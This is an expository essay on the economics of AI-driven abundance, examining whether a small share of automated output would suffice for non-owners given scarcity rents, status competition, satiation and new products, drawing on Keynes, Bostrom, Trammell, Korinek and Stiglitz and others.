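# Consumption that grows with total output, and whether AI abundance must reach most people

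## The argument that even a small share of AI wealth would be enough for everyone

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its furthest form is full automation, in which machines can do all the work people now do for pay, at lower cost. Many people who expect either also expect poverty to end almost as a by-product. In their view, the world would become so rich that everyone could live well if a government or a few generous billionaires gave away a small share of the new wealth. The main reason for doubt is that some kinds of consumption cost more as the economy grows. The people who own the machines might spend so much on such consumption that even a very large economy would leave little for everyone else.

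By December 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, but people still did paid work in every part of the economy.

In an automated economy, income goes mostly to whoever owns the machines. Owners are people who live mainly from capital, such as factories, data centres, land or shares in companies. Non-owners have little or no capital and live from wages or from transfers, which are money, goods or capital given to them without work in return. The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of capital, and the labour share is the rest. Under full automation the labour share would probably fall towards zero, because no employer would pay a person more than the equivalent machine costs. Non-owners would then depend on transfers. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that AI would also remove the mechanism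 that has so far limited the inequality caused by capital accumulation.

### From multiplied output to small transfers

Optimists argue that if AI can do research, run factories and build more machines, output will multiply, perhaps a hundredfold or much more. Basic needs would not grow with it, because a person can eat only so much and needs only one bed and a few coats. The cost of meeting everyone's needs would therefore shrink as a share of output, until a modest tax, or charity alone, could cover it.

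If output grows by a factor *G*, a share *s* of it equals *s* × *G* times today's output. After hundredfold growth, 1% of output equals all of today's output, and dividing that 1% equally among today's population would give each person today's world average income. After thousandfold growth, the same 1% would give each person ten times that. On this reasoning, the break-even share, the smallest share of output that leaves non-owners as well off as before, falls towards zero as the economy grows.

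L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, estimates what people would receive in a deliberately unfavourable case. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human labour in all kinds of work.) Suppose that only the United States captures the wealth from AI, that its government does nothing for the rest of the world, and that foreigners must rely on rich Americans who care about them. If those Americans gave away 1% of American billionaire wealth after it had doubled 16 times, a roughly 70,000-fold increase, every person on Earth would receive $500,000.

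Giving half a million dollars to each of 8 billion people would take $4 quadrillion. For that to be 1% of the billionaires' wealth, their wealth must grow from about $6 trillion to $400 quadrillion, which takes about 16 doublings. If wealth doubles every six months, the gift is affordable in eight years. If wealth grows at 3% a year, a good rate for a rich economy today, it takes about 375 years. L Rudolf L has the fast case in mind and warns that material comfort could still be a problem if growth is slower, or if the arrival of AI strips much of the world's population of power.

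The unit of measurement matters even more than the speed. The calculation measures wealth in "purchasing-power-for-human-needs", so each doubling by definition doubles the food, shelter and care that the money can buy. The sceptics dispute whether fortunes would grow in that sense. One per cent of $6 trillion, divided among 8 billion people, is less than $8 each today. After 16 doublings, this gift would buy what about $500,000 buys now, but only if the price of what people need stays the same while fortunes grow. If that price doubles once for every two doublings of wealth, the gift would buy what about $2,000 buys now. If the price rises as fast as wealth, the gift would still buy only what $8 buys now, however many times wealth doubles.

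Consumption can be called output-scaling if its cost rises roughly in step with total output, because of rivalry, fixed supply or wants without an upper limit. Nobody expects this of bread, but the cost of a home in a city where owners bid for the same land might rise this way. So might the cost of care from a human nurse, since work whose productivity doesn't grow becomes more expensive relative to everything else (economists call this the Baumol effect). Owners' spending absorbs added output if it leaves none of that output for other people. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* gives an example of the worry: in a world with powerful AI but no space settlement, people could be fantastically wealthy and see much of that wealth go into housing, as already happens in rich countries.

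L Rudolf L's essay is mainly about power and relies little on the calculation. States have looked after their citizens partly because they needed educated workers and feared strikes, and AI would remove both reasons. People's comfort would then depend on the benevolence of whoever controls the state or the machines. A poor person might be safe from hunger but still have no way to change anything.

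Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered that essay in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025). He allows that after the "Singularity", his word for a period of runaway AI-driven growth, a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity might "let even the poor live like kings", though he links to what he calls a strong objection. He also thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax the rich far more heavily once capitalists were no longer needed to keep the economy growing. If taxes held the return on capital below the economy's growth rate, large fortunes would shrink relative to the economy. People could also save. At returns of a thousandfold a year, which Alexander suggests as a possibility for the first years, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later.

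Alexander acknowledges that some things would stay scarce. He predicts that anything in fixed supply, such as land on Earth or authentic art, will "balloon in value". In the same essay, he treats old artefacts and Earth real estate as prestige goods and finds unequal ownership of them fairly harmless. This is convincing for art, which people can do without, but less so for land. Most non-owners would presumably still be living on it, and a ballooning price would do great harm to those who pay rent.

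His later, bolder essay, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear falling into a "permanent underclass" if they do not get rich before AI takes over. Alexander notes that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and jokingly concludes that the worst case for such a person is owning a terraformed moon (one engineered to be habitable) in one of Amodei's galaxies. The arithmetic supports the joke, since by Alexander's figure our galaxy has 400 billion stars, and a tenth of a galaxy that size would be about five stars for every person now alive.

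That is a lot of matter, but the pledge is one man's promise, and nobody can know how the very rich will feel about distant strangers after such an upheaval. Trammell expects nearly everything to end up with the heirs of today's wealthiest unless governments tax capital worldwide or the rich become more philanthropic than ever. The essay *on owning galaxies* rejects the whole picture because the picture assumes that property rights survive the arrival of advanced AI, an assumption the essay attributes to a "huge lack of imagination". Alexander himself lists the collapse of ordinary property relations, and human extinction, among the ways his scenario could fail. The size of anyone's share matters only if property survives, and even then the small-share argument has to account for what people want.

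### Wants that may have no end

During the Depression, John Maynard Keynes considered whether growth could ever satisfy people who always want more. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) forecast that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a century. He divided needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of others, and relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying those needs lifts them above their fellows. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they", but thought absolute needs might soon be met well enough that people would prefer to spend their energies on other things. He concluded that a hundred years could bring the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, at least within sight of solution, and he imagined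 three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work.

Goods that satisfy Keynes's second class of needs are now called positional goods, because their value to the holder depends on how they compare with what others have. Keynes did not show that the desire for such goods would shrink. He relied on a change in morals. Once accumulation no longer served society, he thought, people would see the love of money as a "somewhat disgusting morbidity", and although some would still chase wealth, nobody else would feel obliged to applaud. This is partly plausible, since a fortune confers status only while other people are impressed by it. But Keynes was hoping for a cultural change, and rivals who lose interest in money may compete in some other expensive way.

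Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour working week, which was much too optimistic. The Economist puts the average week in the rich world at more than 60 hours in the late nineteenth century and fewer than 40 today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, interviewed for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), estimates that people work perhaps 25% less than in Keynes's day. He says that "greed has triumphed over sloth" and that much of the extra income goes on positional goods. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2012) explains the long hours differently, arguing that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. If so, many people kept working because they had not received the money, and their long hours are poor evidence that human wants are unlimited.

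In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers why demand might never end, even in a world where AI has made human labour obsolete. Readsome's *Deep Utopia*, a summary of the book, lists his reasons. Technology creates costly new needs, and extending life or achieving some digital form of immortality might stay expensive long after food and housing are cheap. Some people are altruists, and there is always more suffering for them to relieve or more joy to create. The rich also compete with each other, and care more about their rank than about how much they have.

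In the interview, Bostrom illustrates rivalry with two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht in the world. One has a 200-metre yacht, the other builds a 210-metre one, and the first then adds 20 metres. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both. The Economist adds the economist Fred Hirsch's claim from the 1970s that as societies get richer, positional goods make up a growing part of what people want, and so a growing share of the economy.

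Bostrom, though, is mainly interested in whether people would still strive and what they would live for. He notes that an unlimited appetite would not keep anyone at work, because nobody would pay a human to do what a machine can do better. His reasons why appetites might be unlimited have different consequences for non-owners. An altruist's endless demand is good for them, and Keynes also thought it would stay reasonable to pursue wealth for others after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself. Competition for bigger yachts does nothing for people without yachts, and may leave them worse off.

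Keynes made his forecast on the condition that there would be no important increase in population, and the small-share argument needs the same condition. If the number of people rises as fast as output, a fixed share of output gives each of them no more than before. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises this objection to Bostrom in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025). He imagines descendants who capture 99.99% of the energy in a region that expands at 99.99% of the speed of light. Even that energy is finite, and whichever lineages of people or AI systems reproduce fastest would fill the region. He guesses that a future without such competition would be unstable, because a single lineage that grows exponentially would restart it. Alexander raises a milder form of the problem. He says that under a basic income someone would have to limit the number of children,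 or one person could create a million and oblige society to support them all. Population growth could therefore use up the available share even if the owners of AI wealth consumed very little themselves, though whether to limit that growth is partly a political choice.

### What to ask of each kind of consumption

Owners' own spending is harder to judge in general, because buying a yacht, a seaside plot or a cancer treatment affects other people in very different ways, but three questions distinguish these cases.

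Satiation is the point at which more of a good adds nothing to a person's wellbeing. People reach it quickly with food, so an owner who becomes a thousand times richer does not eat a thousand times more, and owners' meals take up a shrinking share of output. The wish to have the longest yacht has no satiation point as long as a rival is still building yachts.

Wants differ in whether meeting them uses inputs that other people need. A ticket to the most sought-after concert is a positional good, and The Economist expects people to keep wanting such things in an AI utopia. If two billionaires bid the price of one seat up to a billion dollars, the bidding itself moves money from the buyer to the seller but uses no steel, land or electricity. A longer yacht does use steel and energy, and an estate on the edge of a crowded city uses land where other people could live.

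Spending by the rich can pay other people or benefit them in other ways. A yacht order today pays welders, cooks and crew. Under full automation it would pay mostly the owners of the shipyard's machines, so less of the money would reach non-owners. Some spending helps others without paying them a wage. For example, a billionaire who funds a search for longer life may produce a treatment that anyone can copy cheaply. The extreme case is Bostrom's altruist, whose wants are never satisfied and who claims enormous resources, but nearly all of them go to other people.

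## When spending by owners can use up all new output

Whatever an economy is able to produce in a year, owners consume it, non-owners consume it, somebody builds new machines with it, or nobody orders it and machines stand idle. Owners absorb the gains from growth completely if the non-owners' part ends up no larger than before. Four conditions have to hold together for that to happen:

- Owners receive nearly all income.
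- Owners' wants do not satiate.
- Owners' spending takes inputs away from goods for other people, or it raises the price of something that other people must buy.
- Transfers to non-owners are too small to make up for this.

Full automation would probably put nearly all income in owners' hands. Trammell and Patel compare capital to wells in a desert. The few people who own wells earn a lot, but if they all dig more, the price of water falls so far that their combined income shrinks. Capital has behaved this way so far because extra machines are little use without workers to run them. But machines that need no workers would stay useful however many there were.

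A labour share near zero would not by itself make anyone poorer in absolute terms. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2019) models an economy that combines capital with labour, where a machine can replace a worker perfectly. At first, each extra unit of machine labour lowers wages, and the owners of capital gain exactly what existing labour loses. Over time, owners build more capital, and in the simplest case the wage returns to its old level. If workers earned 60 when output was 100, they still earn 60 when output is 10,000. They can buy as much as before, although their share of income has fallen from 60% to 0.6%.

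This reassuring result holds only if people can make more of everything that matters. Nobody can make more of a fixed-supply good, such as a stretch of coast, so its owner receives a scarcity rent, the income that comes from the limited supply. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if production needs land or other natural resources, real wages eventually fall and the owners of those resources take all the rents. Even if their pay stays the same, workers can also lose their old standard of living when richer people bid up the price of the land they need for housing.

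### How large a share non-owners would need

The harm to non-owners depends on how much of what they buy is in fixed supply, and on how fast the price of that part rises. Suppose total output rises from 100 to 10,000, measured in money that always buys the same amount of ordinary machine-made goods. Non-owners start with 60 and spend all of it. If the price of what they buy stays the same, they need 60 out of 10,000 to live as before, so their break-even share is 0.6%.

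Now suppose that 30% of the basket is a fixed input with no substitute, such as land under housing, and that its price rises 100-fold along with output. Non-owners used to pay 18 for it and now pay 1,800. The rest of the basket still costs 42, so they need 1,842 in total, and the break-even share is 18.4%.

If output grows by a factor *G* and the price of the fixed input by a factor *p*, the general formula for this example is:

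break-even share = 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.3 × *p*) / *G*

If *p* equals 1, the share falls towards zero as *G* grows. If *p* equals *G*, the part for ordinary goods still falls towards zero, but the part for the fixed input stays at 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, however rich the world becomes. Many cases fall between these two, with the fixed input's price rising more slowly than output. The table includes one in which the price rises with the square root of output growth, so it goes up tenfold when output goes up a hundredfold.

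| Total output | Price unchanged | Price rises with the square root of output growth | Price rises in step with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 9.9% | 22.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 18.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 18.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 0.2% | 18.0% |

So a rising price must keep pace with output to defeat the argument that a small share is enough. If the price rises even somewhat more slowly, a small share will eventually be enough, though people may have to live through many years before then. The price could also rise faster than output for a while, and a 200-fold rise would put the break-even share at 36%. It could not rise faster than output forever, because buyers cannot spend more than their entire income on one thing.

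The 18% is the portion of the fixed input that non-owners use, multiplied by the input's share of total income. If 25% of total income goes to land and non-owners use 72% of the land, they need 18% of total income to keep using it. This gives a rough way to judge how worried to be. According to Trammell and Patel, natural resources earn about 5% of world income (much more if urban land is included) and show few signs of earning more. If that lasted, non-owners could keep all the natural resources they use now with less than 5% of output, plus a shrinking amount for everything else. But Trammell and Patel also presume that the resource share would rise to 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world. Non-owners would then need a share of output as large as the portion of the world's resources they were using, and further growth would not reduce it.

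The example makes two pessimistic assumptions. The first is that nothing can replace the fixed input. If people could live equally well on half as much land, they would need 942 and the break-even share would be 9.4%. The second is that non-owners rent. A family that owns its home, or has a secure tenancy at the old rent, does not need 1,800 to stay there. If all non-owners held their land rent-free, they would need only the 42 for ordinary goods, and the break-even share would be 0.42%.

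### Paying more for a thing and using more inputs

The number falls from 18.4% to 0.42% when people own the land they live on, even though the land, food and clothes are the same in both cases. The difference of 1,800 is rent, which passes from one person to another without using anything up. If owners paid non-owners a transfer of 1,842, they would get 1,800 of it back as landlords. Owners as a group would give up only 42 in goods, plus the land they would have liked for themselves.

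The same holds for any existing object, such as an old painting or the billionaires' concert seat. If the seller is another owner, the money stays among owners, and the sale neither helps nor harms anyone else. But a newly built palace, like a longer yacht, uses materials and machine time that could have made other goods.

Only building can literally use up output. If owners order palaces worth 9,980 out of an output of 10,000, only 20 is left for non-owners, who used to have 60. This is a catastrophe for the non-owners, but owners could undo it by giving up 40, or 0.4% of their palaces. Non-owners would then have 60 again, which is 0.6% of output. Endless wants for things that machines can make may explain why owners would refuse to part with that 0.6%, but not why non-owners would need a larger share to break even. The break-even share stays high only if something non-owners buy becomes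 more expensive.

Korinek and Stiglitz treat price changes of this kind as a zero-sum redistribution, at the margin, from workers to the owners of scarce things. A tax on scarcity rents can in principle return the money to workers without discouraging production, since taxing land, for example, doesn't reduce the amount of it.

High prices for existing things often come with real losses too. An owner who buys ten neighbouring houses and turns them into a garden removes ten homes. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a city where rich people who live off rents take the best locations near the centre, and workers move to the edge and spend more of their day commuting. That extra commuting time is lost no matter who receives the rent. The harm depends largely on whether owners want things that others need. Trammell and Patel expect that "quadrillionaires" might bid up the world's most beautiful beach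 but would not want the million or so family houses around Kansas City.

Shares of spending can mislead, because a good may take a growing part of everyone's budget without anyone having less of anything. Coey (2025) gives the example of an economy that makes only houses and computer code, where people want equal amounts of each. Workers get ever better at writing code but no better at building houses. At first, half of them work on each. In the long run, almost all of them build houses, almost all spending goes on houses, and the growth rate falls to zero. Yet people end up with nearly twice as many houses and twice as much code as at the start. Better coding frees workers to build, so people enjoy its gains through more houses even as housing takes up almost all their spending.

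### If owners have had enough

Owners might also stop wanting more. Their palaces would then no longer use up all the new output, but non-owners would not automatically get any of it. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats ten of each a day and wants no more. Once machines do all the fishing and picking, the workers earn nothing and can't buy any of the food. The owners still order 200 items a day, while machines that could supply 10,000 stand idle.

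In Imas's numerical example, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners only 20, so total output falls by almost half even though technology has improved and prices have dropped by 30%. Imas doubts this would happen. People have kept finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and cosmetic surgery. Owners can invest what they don't spend, unless interest rates can't fall far enough to make investment worthwhile. And voters would probably demand social insurance or a public wealth fund long before output fell by that much.

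Owners who invest instead of consuming may keep output from non-owners for a long time, because machines used to build other machines aren't making goods for people to consume. Owners who already had all they wanted to consume could at least share with little sacrifice. In Imas's island example, they could feed everyone without giving up any fish they wanted to eat.

Gilles Saint-Paul's *Distribution and Growth in an Economy with Limited Needs* (2001) models an economy in which people can have enough of any one good but always benefit from a new kind of good. A monopolist owns each good. As productivity rises and customers get close to having enough, cutting prices would hardly increase sales, so the monopolists raise their markups over cost. Beyond some point, wages fall while productivity keeps rising. Monopoly, rather than natural scarcity, keeps the goods expensive. Under full automation,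 high markups would reduce what transfers can buy, just as they reduce what wages can buy in the model, but competition between sellers would prevent this.

In *Secular Satiation*, Saint-Paul (2017) then considers whether an economy would invent new goods fast enough to keep people from having enough of everything. An amount *c* of one good gives wellbeing of *c* − *βc*²/2, which is highest when *c* equals 1/*β*. With *N* goods, maximum wellbeing is *N*/(2*β*), so each new good raises the maximum by 1/(2*β*). A planner who cared about wellbeing would never let people stay at the maximum, because giving them slightly less of every existing good would barely reduce their wellbeing, and the freed resources could go toward a new good that they would really enjoy.

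However, a market can get stuck at the ceiling. Prices reflect what goods cost to make, so inventors cannot tell from prices how little people still gain from the goods they have. If no new goods are on the way, higher productivity even reduces output in the long run, because it takes less capital to keep everyone satisfied. Which way the economy goes can depend on what people expect. If they expect new goods, they save more to buy them, interest rates fall, and cheaper finance helps inventors produce them.

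Saint-Paul also lets people differ in patience. Everyone who is patient enough, given the interest rate, ends up fully satisfied, and everyone else ends up with almost no wealth or consumption. Nothing in the market moves goods from the satisfied to the poor, even though the satisfied have no use for more. The poor in this model are poor because they preferred to consume early, so they don't represent workers who have lost their jobs very well. Still, the model supports Imas's point that satisfied owners and destitute non-owners can coexist.

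In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell gives a reason to think that people with money may never be satisfied, even if they do not care about outdoing anyone. He imagines a society, the Golden Horde, whose only consumer good is horses. More horses make its members better off, but only up to a limit. A middle-class person in a rich country today seems better off than a middle-class member of the Horde could be with any number of horses. Because both have the same rank, the advantage cannot come from status and must come from products that the Horde did not have.

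Trammell's formula for wellbeing depends on total consumption *C* and on the range of products *L*:

*U* = *L* × [1 − (*C*/*L*)^(1−*γ*)] / (*γ* − 1), with *γ* greater than 1

The ceiling is *L*/(*γ* − 1), so it rises with the product range *L*. The value of one more unit of consumption is (*C*/*L*)^(−*γ*), which depends only on how much a person consumes of each product. If *γ* = 2 and consumption rises a hundredfold with no new products, an extra unit is worth a ten-thousandth as much as before. If the product range also grows a hundredfold, an extra unit is worth the same as before. A new product counts towards *L* only if more of the existing products cannot make up for its absence, so a loaf of bread twice the usual size does not count.

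This affects how much owners might give away. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* reprints the abstract of a paper in which Trammell argues that standard growth models exaggerate how far growth will move people from consumption to other goods. In the talk, his example is spending to reduce the risk of human extinction. Richer people should spend more on it once they run out of enjoyable things to buy, but new products keep them from running out. The same presumably applies to charity, because an owner with many new products to buy has less reason to think the money would do more good elsewhere.

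But the argument does not show that new products would use up much of the world's output, since many might be cheap to copy. New products also do not help people who have very little. In Trammell's formula, someone who cannot afford the full range of existing products gains nothing when the range widens. In Saint-Paul's 2001 model, very poor workers always gain from redistribution out of profits, even if it means fewer new products.

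### When cheap goods push money towards scarce ones

If owners spend less on machine-made goods because those goods have become cheap, they have more left to spend on land. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when this happens. The model has an automated good, a fixed-supply good and a basic resource, which people can either consume directly or turn into the automated good. There is a total amount *M* of the basic resource. It takes *q* of it to make one unit of the automated good, and people buy *X* units. The price of the fixed-supply good is *p* and its quantity is *S*. In equilibrium:

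*p* × *S* = (*β*/*γ*) × (*M* − *q* × *X*)

Here *β* and *γ* measure how much people value the fixed-supply good and the basic resource (this *γ* is unrelated to Trammell's). The left side is the total scarcity rent. The right side is a constant times the amount of the basic resource left after producing the automated good, so the rent rises exactly when total spending on the automated good falls.

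Suppose *M* is 100, *β* equals *γ*, and people spend 40 on the automated good, so the rent is 60. Automation then halves the cost of the good. If people buy the same quantity as before, they spend 20 and the rent rises to 80. If they buy twice as much, they still spend 40 and the rent stays at 60. If they buy three times as much, they spend 60 and the rent falls to 40. The change in rent therefore depends on how much more of the good people buy, as well as on how far its cost falls.

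Song's curvature test shows which case applies when everyone has the same tastes and resources. Curvature is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of the automated good falls when people consume 1% more. If curvature is above 1, purchases grow more slowly than the cost falls, and the rent rises. If it is 1, the rent does not change, and if it is below 1, people buy so much more that the rent falls.

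Song simulates an economy in which productivity in the automated sector rises 100,000-fold. With a curvature of 1.8, the price of the fixed-supply good rises by about 7.1 units of the basic resource, which raises the rent from 22% to 50% of all income. With a curvature of 0.6, the price falls by 3.7 units and the rent falls from 27% to 0.5% of all income. A tenant with an average-sized plot would pay half of an average income for it at the higher curvature and almost nothing at the lower one.

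In this model, an endless appetite for machine-made goods among owners would therefore protect tenants, because owners who keep buying gadgets bid less for land than owners who have all the gadgets they want. By the same logic, the new products in Trammell's argument might hold rents down even as they make owners less inclined to give. The protection would weaken if making gadgets took a lot of land, a possibility Song's model leaves out.

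These results are theoretical, and Song's numbers come from invented economies. The model assumes competitive markets, a single fixed-supply good and a particular mathematical form for people's preferences. It also leaves out rivalry for status, which could keep people bidding long after they had enough for their own use. The model is useful in practice mainly because it identifies something economists could measure: whether total spending on automated goods rises or falls as they get cheaper.

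Who owns the scarce good also matters. In Song's model, the share of the fixed-supply good that each person uses is a weighted average of their share of other purchasing power and their share of the good's ownership. With equal weights, non-owners who have 1% of other purchasing power and no land use 0.5% of the land. If they also owned 30% of the land, they would use 15.5% of it and rent out or sell the rest.

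Song applies the same reasoning to compute, the chips and electricity that AI runs on. The owners of a fixed stock of chips can lose their rent even as AI becomes more important. If people want only a certain amount of the automated good, and better technology gets more of it out of each chip, the stock soon exceeds what anyone needs. In the simulation, the owners' rent falls from 64 units to practically zero. If there is instead a hard limit on how much the system can deliver, and people want more than that, buyers bid the price above the cost of production and keep it there, and the rent rises from 446 units to 607. Each extra percentage point of the compute rent that a person owns then adds about 0.3 points to that person's share of the fixed-supply good, whereas with the fixed stock of chips it eventually adds nothing.

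## Status goods that can be produced without limit

The two billionaires in Bostrom's example compete by lengthening their yachts. A yacht is a status good, meaning a positional good that comes in larger or costlier versions, so the competition uses up real inputs. The economist Thorstein Veblen called such buying conspicuous consumption in 1899. He argued that people spend to show their social class and accept high prices because high prices impress others.

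### A contest that leaves the ranking unchanged

Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, compares competition for status to an arms race. Two rival countries keep buying weapons because the worse-armed one could lose its independence, while consuming less than its rival would only hurt its pride. Neither becomes safer, and both have less left for everything else. In Frank's view, families do the same with houses and cars, and once all have upgraded, each has the same rank as before.

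This can happen even if nobody is vain. Frank (2008), in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, gives the example of job candidates who start wearing custom-tailored suits, which makes the other candidates less likely to impress an interviewer. Once everyone has bought such a suit, each candidate presumably has the same chance as before, despite the expense.

The argument requires people to care about rank more for some goods than for others. Frank asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. He reports that most people pick the smaller house, but that most would also rather have four weeks of holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one. People with these preferences spend too much on houses and take too little time off. If rank mattered equally for both,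 the desire to outdo others in housing and the desire to outdo them in time off would cancel out. *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy* (Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner, 2023) likewise derives conditions under which a growing economy stays efficient even though people care about their relative consumption and wealth. So people's desire to be ahead of others does not by itself prove that they waste anything.

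Yachts are close to the worst case among these goods, since much of their appeal may lie in being longer than someone else's. If every owner built a yacht half as long, the ranking would stay the same, and a great deal of steel and machine time would be free for other people. If owners care only about rank, they would lose almost nothing by cutting back together, but each is reluctant to build a shorter yacht alone because that would mean falling behind the others.

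### How large the status share could become

Suppose an owner wants an amount *n* of ordinary goods and no more, and spends all further income on status goods. If the owner's total income is *y*, then:

status share = 1 − *n*/*y*

The share is 90% when income is ten times *n*, and it approaches 100% as income grows. The table compares this with an owner who spends 30% on status at every income.

| Owner's income | Status share if ordinary wants stop at *n* | Ordinary spending in that case | Ordinary spending if status always takes 30% |
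|---|---|---|---|
| 2*n* | 50% | *n* | 1.4*n* |
| 10*n* | 90% | *n* | 7*n* |
| 100*n* | 99% | *n* | 70*n* |
| 1,000*n* | 99.9% | *n* | 700*n* |

If status goods take a constant share of income, even 90%, spending on everything else still grows as fast as income. Ordinary spending can also keep growing when the status share approaches 100%. If it rose with the square root of income, an owner whose income went from 100*n* to 10,000*n* would raise the status share from 90% to 99% and still buy ten times as many ordinary goods. Status goods would absorb all further growth only if ordinary spending stopped growing, and Trammell's point about new products is a reason to doubt that it would.

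*Resource allocation, affluence and deadweight loss when relative consumption matters* (Eaton and Matheson, 2013) examines which preferences make the share of resources that goes to status goods rise as people get richer. It models a good that people value only for having more of it than others. In equilibrium everyone has the same amount, so the good adds nothing to anyone's wellbeing and the resources used to produce it are wasted. Under some preferences, the good crowds out ordinary consumption and leisure, and people become worse off as the economy becomes more productive.

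In the models in *Well‐being and Affluence in the Presence of a Veblen Good* (Eaton and Eswaran, 2009), status goods eventually use up more than all of the added productivity. This can happen because people give up leisure to compete for status, so status goods take up extra working hours as well as the extra output per hour. Under full automation, human work would add nothing to output, so status goods could use up at most what the machines made.

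### When research follows status

Hirsch thought mainly of positional goods whose supply is fixed. *Status Effects and Negative Utility Growth* (Cooper, García-Peñalosa and Funk, 2001) instead models an economy in which firms keep inventing new positional goods. In an earlier version of the paper, Cooper and García-Peñalosa (1998) give the examples of firms turning clothes for manual labour into designer jeans, sports shoes into expensive trainers, and two-way radios into mobile phones.

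Each person in the model belongs to a group of *N* people with identical incomes and divides a budget between ordinary goods and a status good. With *c* for the amount of ordinary goods, *q* for their quality and *P* for the prestige of the status good:

wellbeing = ln(*q* × *c*) + ln(*P*) × (members ranked below − members ranked above)

Rank depends only on who has more of the status good. If everyone's spending were predictable, a rival could win by spending slightly more, so in equilibrium people vary their spending at random. On average they devote this share of their budget to ordinary goods:

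ordinary share = (1 − e^(−*k*)) / *k*, where *k* = 2 × (*N* − 1) × ln(*P*)

When *P* is 1.65, *k* is about 1 for a pair of neighbours and 37% of their spending goes on status, while for a group of 11 *k* is about 10 and status takes 90%. This spending gains them nothing, since on average they end up exactly as well off as a person who buys no status goods and ranks below the whole group.

Researchers can improve the quality of ordinary goods or raise the prestige of status goods, including through advertising. When prestige rises, people spend more on status, a patent on the next status good becomes more profitable, and more researchers switch to status goods. In the long run all of them work on status goods, ordinary goods stop improving, and wellbeing falls at a steady rate. For example, if a group has 11 members and researchers raise prestige by 1% in half of all periods, the average period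 lowers wellbeing about as much as losing 5% of one's ordinary goods.

Several assumptions produce this bleak result. In the model, status goods have no use apart from rank, and each gain in prestige makes people care more about rank. The quality of ordinary goods never affects how people divide their money, so even a major new medicine would not lead anyone to spend a smaller share on status. Cooper and García-Peñalosa call their conclusion "extreme" for this reason. With other preferences, they write, long-run wellbeing could rise, stay level or fall, depending on whether ordinary goods or status goods improve in bigger steps, though it would always grow more slowly than it could. If no researcher works on status goods at the start, wellbeing in the model rises forever.

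The model also holds total output fixed, whereas people expect AI to increase it. Once the contest is well under way, doubling the number of prestige improvements roughly halves the ordinary share. Suppose researchers make one improvement a year and output grows at 3%. Between the hundredth improvement and the two hundredth, the ordinary share would halve while output rose 19-fold, so people would on average buy more than nine times as many ordinary goods. Growth at an ordinary pace would therefore be enough to keep spending on status from absorbing all new output. Wellbeing could still fall, because members of a large group would sometimes stake almost everything on the contest and have little left for ordinary goods.

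### Do luxuries slow research or pay for it?

Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo (2026), in *The Innovation Engel Curve*, raise a different worry, that luxuries involve too little research. They examined 2.1 billion transactions by about 604,000 American households between 2015 and 2019 and matched the sellers to patents. Per dollar of spending, the purchases of the richest 1% were 22% less innovation-intensive by the value of the sellers' patents, and 35% less by citation-weighted patent counts.

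In the model, people can get enough mass-market goods, and they spend the rest of their money on exclusive goods made by a fixed number of artisans. When income shifts to the rich, demand for mass-market goods falls and inventing new ones becomes less profitable. Economic growth per person in the United States slowed from 2.13% a year in the 1980s to 1.65% in the 2010s. In the model, rising inequality accounts for 40% of that slowdown, or about 0.2 percentage points a year. The paper also raises the question of who would buy mass-produced goods if the gains from automation went to a few households. A machine economy might escape part of the problem if machines could make exclusive goods too and buyers didn't insist on human artisans.

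The same data allow a rough test of the status-share formula. Carvalho and his co-authors call a firm a luxury firm if more than half its sales go to the 1% of households that spend the most. Those households spend 30% of their money at luxury firms, and everyone else spends less than 1%. The top 1% by income spend about $358,000 a year, over five times as much as households just above the middle. If the rich wanted no more ordinary goods than households just above the middle buy, the formula would put their status share at about 80%. The true share could be higher than 30%, since a builder that isn't a luxury firm can also sell an ostentatious house. Still, the gap between 30% and 80% suggests that demand for ordinary goods keeps growing well beyond a middle-class level.

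*Transforming Luxuries into Necessities* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) links purchases that American households scanned at home from 2004 to 2016 to the makers of the products. Firms that sold more to richer households filed four to six times as many patents per dollar of sales as the others. This need not contradict the earlier patent findings, because the two studies cover different parts of the market. The paper covers groceries, toiletries and other household goods, and its "rich" are roughly the top tenth. A better shampoo for prosperous families probably takes more research to develop than a cheap one, while the richest 1% may spend much of their extra money on things that need little research.

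In that study, the average price had fallen by about 21% twelve years after a firm entered a product category, and the typical buyer ranked about four percentiles lower in the income distribution. *Engel's Treadmill* (2023) describes a perpetual process in which people come to see old luxuries as necessities as they grow richer, and inventors move on to new luxuries. If owners' spending worked this way, it would pay for the early, expensive versions of things that other people could have later. Mobile phones were still a status symbol when Cooper and García-Peñalosa wrote about them, and they're now ordinary for billions of people.

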